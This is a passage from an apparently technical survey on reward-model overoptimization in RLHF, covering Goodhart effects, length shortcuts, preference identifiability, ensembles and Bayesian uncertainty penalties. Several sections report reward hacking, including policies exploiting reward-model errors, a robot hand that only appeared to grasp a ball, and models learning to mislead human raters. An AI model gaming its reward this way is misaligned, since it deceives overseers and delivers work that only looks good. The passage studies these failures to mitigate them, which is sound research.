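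The policy must also have no information about the rewards beyond the comparisons. If users search for prompts on which the reward model errs, the prompts depend on the rewards and the data, and the chosen responses will be worse than predicted. A pretrained language model breaks this assumption because it has learned from human text which answers people tend to like. If it often produces a response, that is evidence that the response is good, but a posterior mean based only on the comparisons ignores this evidence.

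### Selecting on a noisy score

A Gaussian example shows how much the prior matters. True rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the score of each response is its true reward plus an independent error with the same mean and variance. A response with a score of 3 has probably benefited from a favourable error. Because the two variances are equal, half of the score is true reward on average, so the posterior mean is 3 · 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5. A system that takes the score at face value predicts a reward of 3. If a designer wrongly sets the prior variance of the rewards to 4, the prediction is 3 · 4/(4 + 1) = 2.4.

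The right prior would also give 2.4 if the error variance were a quarter as large, for instance because the score averaged four independent measurements. An overestimate of 0.9 can therefore come from a prior that is too wide or from treating the data as more precise than they are, and the number alone doesn't show which.

All three methods rank the responses in the same order, so best-of-n would pick the same one with each. The difference matters if the system could instead give a standard answer with a known reward of 2. The raw score and the wide prior would both favour the new response, even though its average reward is only 1.5.

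Even the correct prior can mislead for an unusual person. If someone finds 1,000 responses equally good, each with a true reward of 0, the highest score is entirely error and averages about 3.2. The posterior mean for that response is then about 1.6 instead of 0. The identity still holds, because a draw from this prior would practically never give 1,000 equal rewards.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* notes that the need for a correct prior is often mentioned as a limitation of Bayesian methods. It describes one response, PAC-Bayesian bounds, which measure how well a prior agrees with the training data without assuming that the prior is correct. These bounds can help a designer decide whether to trust the posterior or the raw estimate, but the survey describes work on them as mostly theoretical.

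Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage formula for a proxy that equals the gold reward plus noise. They call the effect regressional Goodhart, a term from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of the forms of Goodhart's law. The law says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If regressional Goodhart were the only effect, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy reward, only more slowly. The gold reward in their experiments eventually fell, so they infer that the noise had a different distribution from the one assumed or that another Goodhart effect was present.

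A small change to the example produces such a fall. Suppose one response in a thousand is of an unusual kind, whose true rewards have a mean of −2 and again a variance of 1, and whose scores have an error variance of 15. The last two columns of the table describe responses with exactly the given score.

| Score | Responses needed, on average, for one score at least this high | Share of unusual responses | Average true reward |
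|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 420 | 0.6% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 3.8% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 30,000 | 28% | 1.7 |
| 7 | 79,000 | 85% | −0.7 |
| 8 | 160,000 | 99% | −1.3 |

Up to a score of about 5, stronger selection mostly finds better ordinary responses. Ordinary responses rarely score much higher, so beyond that, selection increasingly picks unusual responses with large errors.

A learner with the right model would avoid this decline. If it couldn't tell the two kinds of response apart, its posterior mean would equal the values in the last column, and it would prefer a response with a score of 5 to one with a score of 8. If it could recognise the unusual kind, it would estimate the reward of an unusual response with a score of 8 at −1.4. A learner that assumed the ordinary error variance everywhere would predict 4 for the same response.

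Gao and colleagues use the term "extremal Goodhart" for a proxy's failures outside its training distribution. In their illustration, longer answers are always better in the training data, and the proxy keeps rewarding length even where longer answers are no longer better. They expect this effect to be the main cause of the fall in gold reward and to account for most of β in their formulas. They attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy reward to regressional Goodhart. On this reading, collecting new comparisons during optimization reduces the extremal part and leaves the regressional part unchanged. They did not test these attributions by varying one effect at a time.

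A reward model's error on an unusual response is mostly the difference between the learned reward function and the true one, which agree on the training data. The size of the error depends on which function the architecture, pretraining and training favour among those that fit the data. Extremal Goodhart, the part of overoptimization that comes from pushing into unusual responses, therefore tells us the most about the implicit prior.

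### Four causes and how to tell them apart

The proxies in these experiments were single trained networks. The identity doesn't apply to them, so their gold reward could have fallen even if their implicit prior had been perfect. A gap between proxy and gold reward can have at least four causes, and they need different fixes.

| Cause | A change that should narrow the gap | A change that should do little |
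|---|---|---|
| A point estimate in place of a posterior | Averaging over the posterior, with the same prior and data | Optimizing a single function from another training run |
| Too little data | More comparisons of the same kind | More passes through the same comparisons |
| Inductive biases that fit the true reward badly | Different features, architecture or pretraining, or comparisons of unusual responses | More comparisons of the same kind |
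| A wrong observation model | A better account of how people choose, or another kind of evidence | More comparisons, or a larger network |

The first two causes overlap. An exact posterior also removes the gap when data are scarce, because it predicts little gain where it has little evidence. The gold reward stays low until there are more comparisons, so one has to check both its level and the gap.

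Testing whether the problem is too little data also takes a lot of data. If the peak gold reward grows like √log M, doubling the number of comparisons M from 300,000 to 600,000 raises √log M by less than 3%. Little or no improvement from doubling the data is therefore compatible with every row of the table.

Experiments with gold models largely exclude the fourth cause, since the labels contain no human mistakes. But the labels in the experiments by Gao and colleagues also had no noise, while Bradley–Terry training assumes that close choices are nearly random. Such labels distort the scale of the learned rewards, so they later rescaled each proxy on a validation set with probabilistic labels. A wrong scale cannot change which response best-of-n picks, so it can't explain why the gold reward fell.

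### The case against the posterior mean

Averaging over reward functions matters most for responses that nobody has compared. If the posterior gives 60% probability to a reward function that scores such a response 5, and 40% to one that scores it −10, the response's mean reward is −1. A system that optimizes the more probable function would choose this response over a familiar one with a reward of 1. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes more generally that point estimates can mislead.

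In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) recommend using the most probable reward function (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) instead of the posterior mean, because the optimal policy for the posterior mean can contradict the demonstrations.

One example has five states in a row and a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns it to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between them. The first action is best in every state, and the demonstrations show it in every state. The learner estimates only the two end rewards, using Gaussian priors centred on the true values with a variance of 1, and restricts both rewards to the range from 0 to 1. The optimal policy for the posterior mean takes the wrong action in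 the leftmost state, while the MAP estimate gives the right policy. Under a uniform prior, the policy for the posterior mean is wrong in two states, and the MAP estimate still gives the right policy.

The Gaussian prior is less accurate than it appears. Restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 changes the two prior means from 0.1 and 1 to 0.47 and 0.54. If an agent at the end of the row stays in place when it can't move further, the first action is best in the leftmost state only when the right end is worth at least 3.9 times the left end. This has a probability of about 16% under the prior. The true rewards are therefore atypical of the prior, and the demonstrations were too weak to correct the prior.

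The contradiction also depends on an observation model that allows mistakes. Choi and Kim show that a policy is optimal for exactly those reward functions that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Any average of such functions also satisfies the inequalities. If the learner knew the demonstrator was optimal and had seen its action in every state, every reward function left in the posterior would make the demonstrated policy optimal, and so would the posterior mean.

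Under the action-by-action model, a function that makes the demonstrated action slightly worse than another is only slightly less probable, because people sometimes make small mistakes. Departing from the demonstration can therefore minimize expected loss, as Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies. A designer who finds the departure unreasonable has more trust in the demonstrator than the model reflects, and should raise α or change the prior.

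Choi and Kim also compared the MAP estimate with the posterior mean in gridworlds, using the same likelihood and the Gaussian prior that had generated the rewards. The MAP estimate lost less value in all four settings where both methods produced results. In one setting, the losses were 0.16 for the MAP estimate and 2.21 for the posterior mean, but they were much closer in the others, such as 0.77 and 0.90. An exact posterior mean under the right model would have the lowest expected loss. However, the demonstrator was optimal while the likelihood allowed mistakes, the posterior mean came from a sampling algorithm, and each result averaged only ten sets of demonstrations. The MAP estimate may thus be safer when the posterior comes from a wrong model or is computed inaccurately, although it is overconfident about options far from the data.

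### Shortcuts that fit the comparisons

A reward model that predicts new comparisons almost perfectly has little left to learn from more of the same kind. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used this test on three simulated robot tasks. They used a known reward function to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories and gave the reward model all the information needed to compute that function. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

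| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A policy can also fail because reinforcement learning went wrong. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which agents trained on the true reward can learn to run right and ignore the coin, because the coin was always on the right during training. Tien and colleagues ruled out a reinforcement learning failure by comparing both policies on the learned reward. The policy that failed scored higher in every task, so training had successfully maximized the wrong function. The labels came from the true reward, so a wrong observation model is an unlikely cause.

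In the feeding task, most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, whereas the true reward depended on the distance between them. The two measures agree in front of the face, but past the mouth the signed difference keeps falling while the distance grows, and the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

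A universal prior might not have prevented this. Let d be the signed difference, and suppose the only candidate reward functions are −d and −|d|. They agree whenever d is positive, so comparisons between positions in front of the mouth leave the prior odds unchanged. If the program without the absolute value is one bit shorter, its prior probability is twice as high. At a distance x behind the mouth, the posterior mean is then (2/3)x − (1/3)x = x/3, which rises with x, so an ideal Bayesian robot would also move the spoon behind the head.

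Two of every three people drawn from this prior would want the spoon there, so the robot would be right on average over the prior, but no real person wants that. The robot needs either knowledge about people, which pretraining on human text might supply, or a comparison in the right place. If a person prefers the spoon at the mouth to a point 2 units behind it, the odds on the distance reward rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. Its probability goes from 33% to 79%, and the posterior mean reward now decreases behind the head. Tien and colleagues likewise stress covering the possible situations and using methods that ask for feedback repeatedly or actively.

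They also changed the features without changing the task. The true reward for reaching a target doesn't depend on the arm's joint angles or angular velocities, but the network had received both. The more of these inputs remained, the worse the policy performed. Removing them greatly improved the policy but only slightly improved accuracy on new comparisons, which is good evidence for the third cause. In other experiments, some models with over 99% accuracy still led to poor policies.

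For language models, the best-documented shortcut is answer length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to general questions), Stack (preferences inferred from upvotes on technical answers) and RLCD (synthetic dialogues). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they compared rewards before and after training among responses in the same 20-token length band. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length.

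| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before / after training (tokens) | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The judges were language models, which may favour long answers. But the longest of eight responses won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these responses were longer than the length-only policy's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made that policy write more descriptive answers instead of padding. Length may also indicate informativeness, so a correlation with length is not in itself an error. Gao and colleagues use a similar case to explain causal Goodhart. If informativeness makes answers both longer and better,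 selecting for length yields longer answers that need not be better.

The preference for length could come from the comparisons or from the network. Singhal and colleagues tested this by balancing the data so that longer answers had no advantage. The correlation between reward and length then fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, so much of the preference there came from the comparisons. Accuracy on WebGPT also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, which suggests that the model had learned little else. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.67 to 0.62, so either the network itself favours length or it relies on another feature that correlates with length.

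A data-augmentation method lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. Reward functions that depend much less on length can therefore predict the comparisons equally well, but ordinary training did not find them. Removing one known shortcut may leave others that fit the data just as well. Rafailov and colleagues tried correcting for length, but this did not stop overoptimization.

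### Telling goals from mistakes

Better features and wider coverage do not correct a wrong model of what people observed. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier robot hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. A learner that assumes people saw what actually happened will take their approval as evidence that they value this behaviour.

A designer could instead try to learn how people choose along with what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, even if we observe what a person would do in every state. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. For any π, every reward function belongs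 to a compatible pair, because one possible planner ignores the rewards and always outputs π.

A learner in this position can't rely on a cautious policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret, where regret is the value lost compared with the best policy.

A universal prior over planner–reward pairs looks like a natural remedy. However, every compatible pair can generate π with one short extra instruction, which applies p to R. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself, and three useless pairs come close to this minimum:

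- The reward is always zero, and the planner ignores it and outputs π.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner maximizes immediate reward.
- The reward is the negative of the previous one, and the planner minimizes immediate reward.

A system that adopted the first reward would have no reason to prefer any action over another. With the second, it would copy the person, including their mistakes, and with the third, it would avoid whatever the person would do.

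Suppose the person's policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, and each useless pair takes 50 bits more than the policy. A pair that captures what the person wants and where they go wrong might take 1,000 bits more. The universal prior would then favour each useless pair over this one by 2^950 to 1. All the pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, so observing more of it cannot change these odds.

The argument's weak point is the figure of 1,000 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless pairs are close to the minimum complexity if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that reasonable pairs are more complex. A reasonable pair, they argue, has to specify the strength of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate or for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures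 and individuals, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions, so such a pair would contain information that isn't in the behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot separate the reasonable reward from its exact negative.

People nevertheless infer each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. The Bradley–Terry model with a positive β is a crude example, because it assumes that mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in reward grows. Pretraining may provide better ones, since people often write about what they wanted and what they regret. But writing is also behaviour, so using those remarks requires assuming that people are mostly right about their own mistakes.

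Accuracy on held-out choices cannot detect this kind of error, because a wrong pair may predict the choices perfectly. Detecting it requires a second kind of evidence about the same rewards, such as judgements made after careful study or checkable answers. If quick approval rises during optimization while the checked quality does not, as in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the observation model is at fault regardless of the prior. Preferring the careful judgement to the quick one is still a normative assumption, although few people would dispute it.

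## Ensembles and approximate posteriors for neural reward models

Of the four causes of the gap between proxy and gold reward, using a point estimate instead of a posterior has the most direct remedy, which is to model the uncertainty that the point estimate omits. If this were the only cause, a good approximation to the posterior would remove overoptimization. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a large network, so researchers train several reward models and compare their scores, fit a Gaussian around the weights of one model, or train a network to output a distribution instead of a single score.

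### Combining several scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train k reward models, usually five, on the same comparisons and from the same pretrained language model. Only the random seed differs, which changes the starting weights of the head and the order of the data. The system then optimizes one of three combined scores:

- Mean: (1/k) · Σᵢ Rᵢ
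- Minimum: minᵢ Rᵢ
- Variance-penalized: mean − λ · variance

In the table, three reward models score three answers to one prompt. The penalty strength λ is 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n sampling.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 1.99 |
| Odd | 6, 5, −2 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 12.7 | −3.3 |
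| Padded | 5.2, 5.0, 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.03 | 4.99 |

The mean ranks the odd answer above the familiar one, while both cautious rules do the reverse. If the three models were draws from a correct posterior, their mean would approximate the posterior mean, and choosing the odd answer would be right on average. The cautious rules make sense for a designer who doubts the posterior or cares more about avoiding bad outcomes than gaining good ones. Every rule picks the padded answer if it is also available. If that answer's true reward is 0 and all three models overrate long answers, no way of combining their scores could reveal the mistake.

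Minimums and variances also require a common zero point, but comparisons determine each model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. If one model's scores are all 10 units lower than the others', the minimum is always that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls every model's constant towards the same value.

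### Does disagreement predict error?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already tested whether ensembles of fine-tuned language models are more uncertain where they are wrong. They used human comparisons of summaries and trained each model on a random half of the data, with its own randomly initialized head. To measure errors exactly, they trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human data, used it to label a subset for the ensemble, and treated its probabilities as the truth.

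The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with 3 models and 0.36 with 42, and even the higher figure corresponds to only about 13% of the variance. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so summaries given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. But those probabilities also reflect the noise in people's choices, whereas disagreement should isolate the models' uncertainty, which it did poorly here.

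Gleave and Irving also used a 417-million-parameter ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons for its own training, picking each from 16 random candidates. Choosing the pairs on which the models disagreed most did no better than choosing at random. In Bıyık and colleagues' robot experiments, by contrast, a GP learned faster when it was used to choose the questions. Gleave and Irving suspect that their models were too similar because all started from the same pretrained network. They point out that staying close to that network also makes fine-tuning efficient. Their test covered only summarization and could draw only on existing pairs, so it may understate what active learning could achieve elsewhere.

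Coste and colleagues reported much better results in a set-up modelled on that of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in one version they flipped 25% of the labels. The main proxies had 44 million parameters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules achieved a higher final gold reward than a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, while the mean showed some when the labels were noisy.

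Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

These gains are consistent with the weak correlations that Gleave and Irving found, because averaging cancels errors that differ between models even when their disagreement doesn't reveal which answers contain those errors. With clean labels, the plain mean also improved results, so averaging probably explains much of that gain. The flipped labels were also random, unlike errors that annotators share.

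### Pretraining seeds and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed and therefore the sample of text each model was trained on. Fine-tuning each one five times gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different answers out of the same 16 more than half the time, both in summarization and in dialogue.

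They built ensembles of five whose members differed in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. For summaries, they measured how often the best of up to 64 samples beat the starting policy's output, according to a larger reward model. With 3-billion-parameter models and the mean as the combined score, the results were:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
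| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

These results support Gleave and Irving's suspicion about the shared starting point. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's score eventually fell for many single models and many fine-tuning ensembles, but it fell for pretraining ensembles only when their members were the smallest size. However, the larger model had been trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on those data, showed more overoptimization. On a third task, which rewarded only factual consistency, neither kind of ensemble helped much.

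Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the behavior of policies trained with pretraining ensembles. In dialogue, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. After training, about 50% of answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the source. Training for factual consistency produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. In each case the members had learned to reward the same feature, and optimization pushed that feature far beyond its range in the training data.

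A simple model shows why disagreement misses these errors. Write each member's score as

Rᵢ(y) = R\*(y) + b(y) + eᵢ(y),

where R\* is the true reward, b is an error that all members share and eᵢ is an independent error with variance s². The differences between members depend only on the eᵢ, so their variance estimates s² and contains no trace of b. Adding members reduces the independent part of the mean's error to s²/k and leaves b unchanged. Suppose that each member's total error has a variance of 1, of which 0.9 is shared. Five members then reduce the variance of the mean's error from 1 to 0.92, and a hundred reduce it to 0.901. The ensemble meanwhile reports a variance of about 0.1. Selecting for a high mean still selects for a high b.

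Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared errors to extrapolation. Ensembles usually estimate uncertainty well for inputs near the boundary between two predictions, but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members may all continue the same trend. The ReLU network that predicted nine times the highest possible reward in binary world is a simple example, because five networks that had learned its formula would agree perfectly despite the error.

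Models from different developers might share fewer errors, since differences in pretraining give them different values. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked a language model whether answers to school mathematics problems were correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward for training another model. With Qwen3-4B in both roles, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%. When training continued long past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic and presented their answer as the only logical conclusion.

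They then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators from four developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy showed the same late collapse. Averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators say "Yes" with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.01, the average of the logarithms gives a probability of 0.29, whereas the ordinary average is 0.68. The policy evidently found wording that most of the evaluators accepted. Telling the evaluator the true answer on 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse. Those answers supplied information that none of the evaluators had and that no estimate of their uncertainty could have provided. The evaluators answered a written question and were not trained on comparisons, so their weaknesses may differ from those of ordinary reward models.

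Running several reward models also takes a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains one reward model with several specialized parts, then merges them into a single network. During reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, versions with four or six active parts generally reached higher gold rewards than four-model ensembles under any of the three rules, though the gold rewards still declined after peaking. The ordinary reward model in this comparison is a weak baseline because it chose the right answer in only 44.6% of pairs on one helpfulness test, which is worse than guessing.

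### A Gaussian around one set of weights

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) estimates the uncertainty of a single reward model after ordinary training. It applies the Laplace approximation, which Chu and Ghahramani used for GP rewards, to the weights of a low-rank adapter, a small trainable correction to a frozen network.

1. Train the adapter on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/λ on each adapter weight, the trained weights θ̂ are the peak of the posterior.
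2. Compute the curvature H of the total training loss at θ̂. It is large in directions where changing the weights would quickly worsen the fit.
3. Replace the posterior with a Gaussian centred on θ̂ with covariance Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.
4. For a new response, compute the gradient g of its reward with respect to the adapter weights. Treating the network as linear near θ̂ gives the reward a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the ordinary score and whose variance is gᵀΣg.
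5. Subtract k times the standard deviation, or k times the variance, from the score.

Suppose there are two adapter weights, λ is 1, and the curvature is 99 for the first weight and 0 for the second. Their posterior variances are 0.01 and 1. If a response's reward depends on only one weight, with a gradient of 1, its standard deviation is 0.1 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The method therefore penalizes responses whose rewards depend on directions the comparisons did not constrain. The linear approximation in step 4 makes the result a GP posterior again, with the kernel g(x) · g(x′)/λ.

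The choice of penalty matters when a reward model extrapolates. Suppose the learned reward rises by 1 per unit of length, and the posterior standard deviation of that slope is 0.1. An answer of length t then has a predicted reward of t with a standard deviation of 0.1t. With k = 1, subtracting the standard deviation leaves 0.9t, which grows without limit. Subtracting the variance leaves t − 0.01t², which peaks at t = 50. If no training answer was longer than 5, even the variance penalty stops the policy much too late. The posterior standard deviation is too small at these lengths because the model assumes that reward is linear in length.

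Yang and colleagues tested the method with a 70-million-parameter proxy and the same gold model as Coste and colleagues, using up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. The unpenalized proxy's gold reward fell at high KL divergence, and the penalized versions did considerably better. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better. Best-of-n can only select answers that the starting policy already produces, so this experiment didn't test the extreme extrapolation that reinforcement learning can reach.

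They also combine the method with ensembles, treating the members' posteriors as independent. The variance of the average is then the sum of the members' variances divided by k². If each of the three models that scored the odd answer has a variance of 1, the average has a variance of 1/3, even though their scores range from −2 to 6. Treating the members as alternative hypotheses would add the variance between their scores, for a total of 13.7. The independence assumption is also doubtful for models that share a pretrained network.

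### Networks that output a distribution

Variational methods choose a convenient family of distributions q and train a network to find the member closest to the posterior. They maximize

E_q[log P(D | R)] − KL(q ‖ P(R)),

which rewards fitting the data D and penalizes moving away from the prior. Chan and van der Schaar apply this to demonstrations with a network that outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the reward of each state. They avoid planning for every sampled reward by training a second network to represent the long-run values Q and computing the probability of the demonstrated actions from those values. To keep the two networks consistent, the objective includes the log-probability under q of the reward that the values imply, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action.

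Their prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the KL term for each reward is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is smallest at μ = 0 and σ = 1, so it would restore full uncertainty wherever the data provide no information about the reward. But training evaluates the term only at states in the demonstrations, a limitation that Bajgar and colleagues' method shares. The formula also treats each reward separately, so it is the same for every GP with this mean and variance, whatever its kernel. The GP prior therefore adds no assumption about how rewards at different states are related, and the network's inductive bias supplies one instead.

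Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use a variational posterior with a more informative prior. The reward is a sum of factors,

r(x, y) = Σⱼ θⱼ(x, y) · Φⱼ,

where θⱼ measures how strongly a response shows factor j, and Φⱼ is that factor's weight in all responses. Both must be non-negative, and Gamma priors push most of them towards zero. The language model outputs the parameters of a Weibull distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers, for each θⱼ. An answer that shows none of the factors gets a reward of 0, the lowest possible. This makes the model cautious about unfamiliar answers if they activate few factors, but nothing in the formula ensures that they do.

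With 40,000 training comparisons and Google's Gemma 2B as the base, the accuracies on three test sets were:

| Reward model | Unified Feedback | HHH Alignment | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 68.8% | 70.3% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 65.2% |
| Bayesian non-negative | 74.2% | 83.6% | 72.5% |

With the newer Gemma 2 as the base, the gain over the single model was only 2.7 points on Unified Feedback, the source of the training data. On a test set in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. Duan and colleagues also report that in best-of-n sampling their model stayed aligned with a gold reward, while the ordinary model was overoptimized. After reinforcement learning with their reward, two experts compared the trained policy with the starting model on 50 pairs of answers. They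 preferred the trained policy in 51% of cases and the starting model in 31%.

The ensemble gained far less, although it too averages over several reward functions. The improvement may therefore come mostly from the sparse prior, which changes the reward functions the model favours, rather than from the model's uncertainty estimates. That would fit the evidence that badly matched inductive biases cause much of the gap.

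Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, place the distribution on the preference itself. Their model takes a few example comparisons and a new pair of responses as input, and outputs a utility u and a confidence s for each response in the pair. These define a Beta distribution over the probability z that a person prefers the first response. Its mean is the usual logistic function of u₁ − u₂, and its width depends on the confidences. Training maximizes the expected log-probability of the person's choice minus a penalty for moving away from a uniform prior on z. The penalty's weight is λ/N, where N is the number of examples.

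Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for one pair has a single minimum, at Beta(1 + N/λ, 1), which is exactly the posterior after seeing the same choice N/λ times. With λ = 1 and one example, the predicted probability stops at 2/3. With 16 examples it stops at 17/18, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.8. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the difference could grow without limit.

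They describe this as a guarantee against overoptimizing the reward model, but it concerns the fit to training pairs and doesn't limit the error on a response that a policy finds later. The optimal width also depends only on N and λ, so a network that fitted every training pair perfectly would assign the same confidence to all pairs with the same number of examples. The examples seem more useful than the confidence. As their number grew, accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench rose from 60.5% to 70.8%, because the model could infer from them which standard to apply.

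### A bonus or a penalty for uncertainty

A system that has a distribution over rewards still needs one number to optimize. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive two candidates for the KL-penalized objective. If p is the distribution of a response's reward and β the strength of the KL penalty, they are

R_opt = β · ln E_p[exp(r/β)]

R_rob = −β · ln E_p[exp(−r/β)].

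R_opt comes from a Bayesian calculation that treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is "optimal" and averages this probability over the uncertain reward. R_rob comes from robust optimization, in which an imagined adversary replaces p with a worse distribution and is penalized by β times the KL divergence between the two.

For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(tr) is exp(tμ + t²σ²/2). Setting t to 1/β and −1/β gives

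R_opt = μ + σ²/(2β) and R_rob = μ − σ²/(2β).

Marginalizing in this way adds a bonus for variance, and robust optimization subtracts a penalty of the same size. With μ = 1, σ² = 4 and β = 2, the effective reward is 2 under marginalization and 0 under robust optimization. In the robust case, the adversary lowers the mean from 1 to −1, and adding the penalty of 1 on the adversary again gives 0.

A Bayesian treatment of the reward therefore doesn't automatically make a system cautious or produce a bonus. By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, a system that maximizes expected reward uses μ and ignores the variance. The bonus depends on treating exp(r/β) as a probability, which Hahami and colleagues acknowledge is informal for a Gaussian, because the expression can exceed 1. The penalty depends on the adversary, which represents distrust of the posterior. A designer who wants caution has to add it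 as a separate assumption.

The three ensemble rules are special cases or approximations of R_rob. R_rob approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β goes to zero, and for a Gaussian it equals the variance-penalized score with λ = 1/(2β). The Gaussian assumption makes a large difference for the odd answer in the first table. With β = 1, its exact R_rob is −0.9, but its variance-penalized score is −3.3, lower than any of the three models' scores. For the padded answer, both formulas give about 5.0 because the models agree. The odd answer's R_opt is 5.2, which would rank it above even the padded answer.

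Hahami and colleagues recommend λ = 1/(2β) as a default, though they tie the adversary's strength to the KL penalty only for simplicity. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of β = 0.01 in reinforcement learning, for which the default λ would be 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in best-of-n. A coefficient that large needs an accurate variance estimate, but an estimate from five models typically has a relative error of about 71%.

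### What caution costs

Penalizing uncertainty also rejects good answers. Suppose an unfamiliar answer has a posterior mean of 3 and a variance of 4, and a familiar one has a known reward of 2. With λ = 0.5, the unfamiliar answer scores 1, so the system chooses the familiar one. If the posterior is right, the unfamiliar answer had a 69% chance of being better, and the system gives up one unit of reward on average each time it makes this choice.

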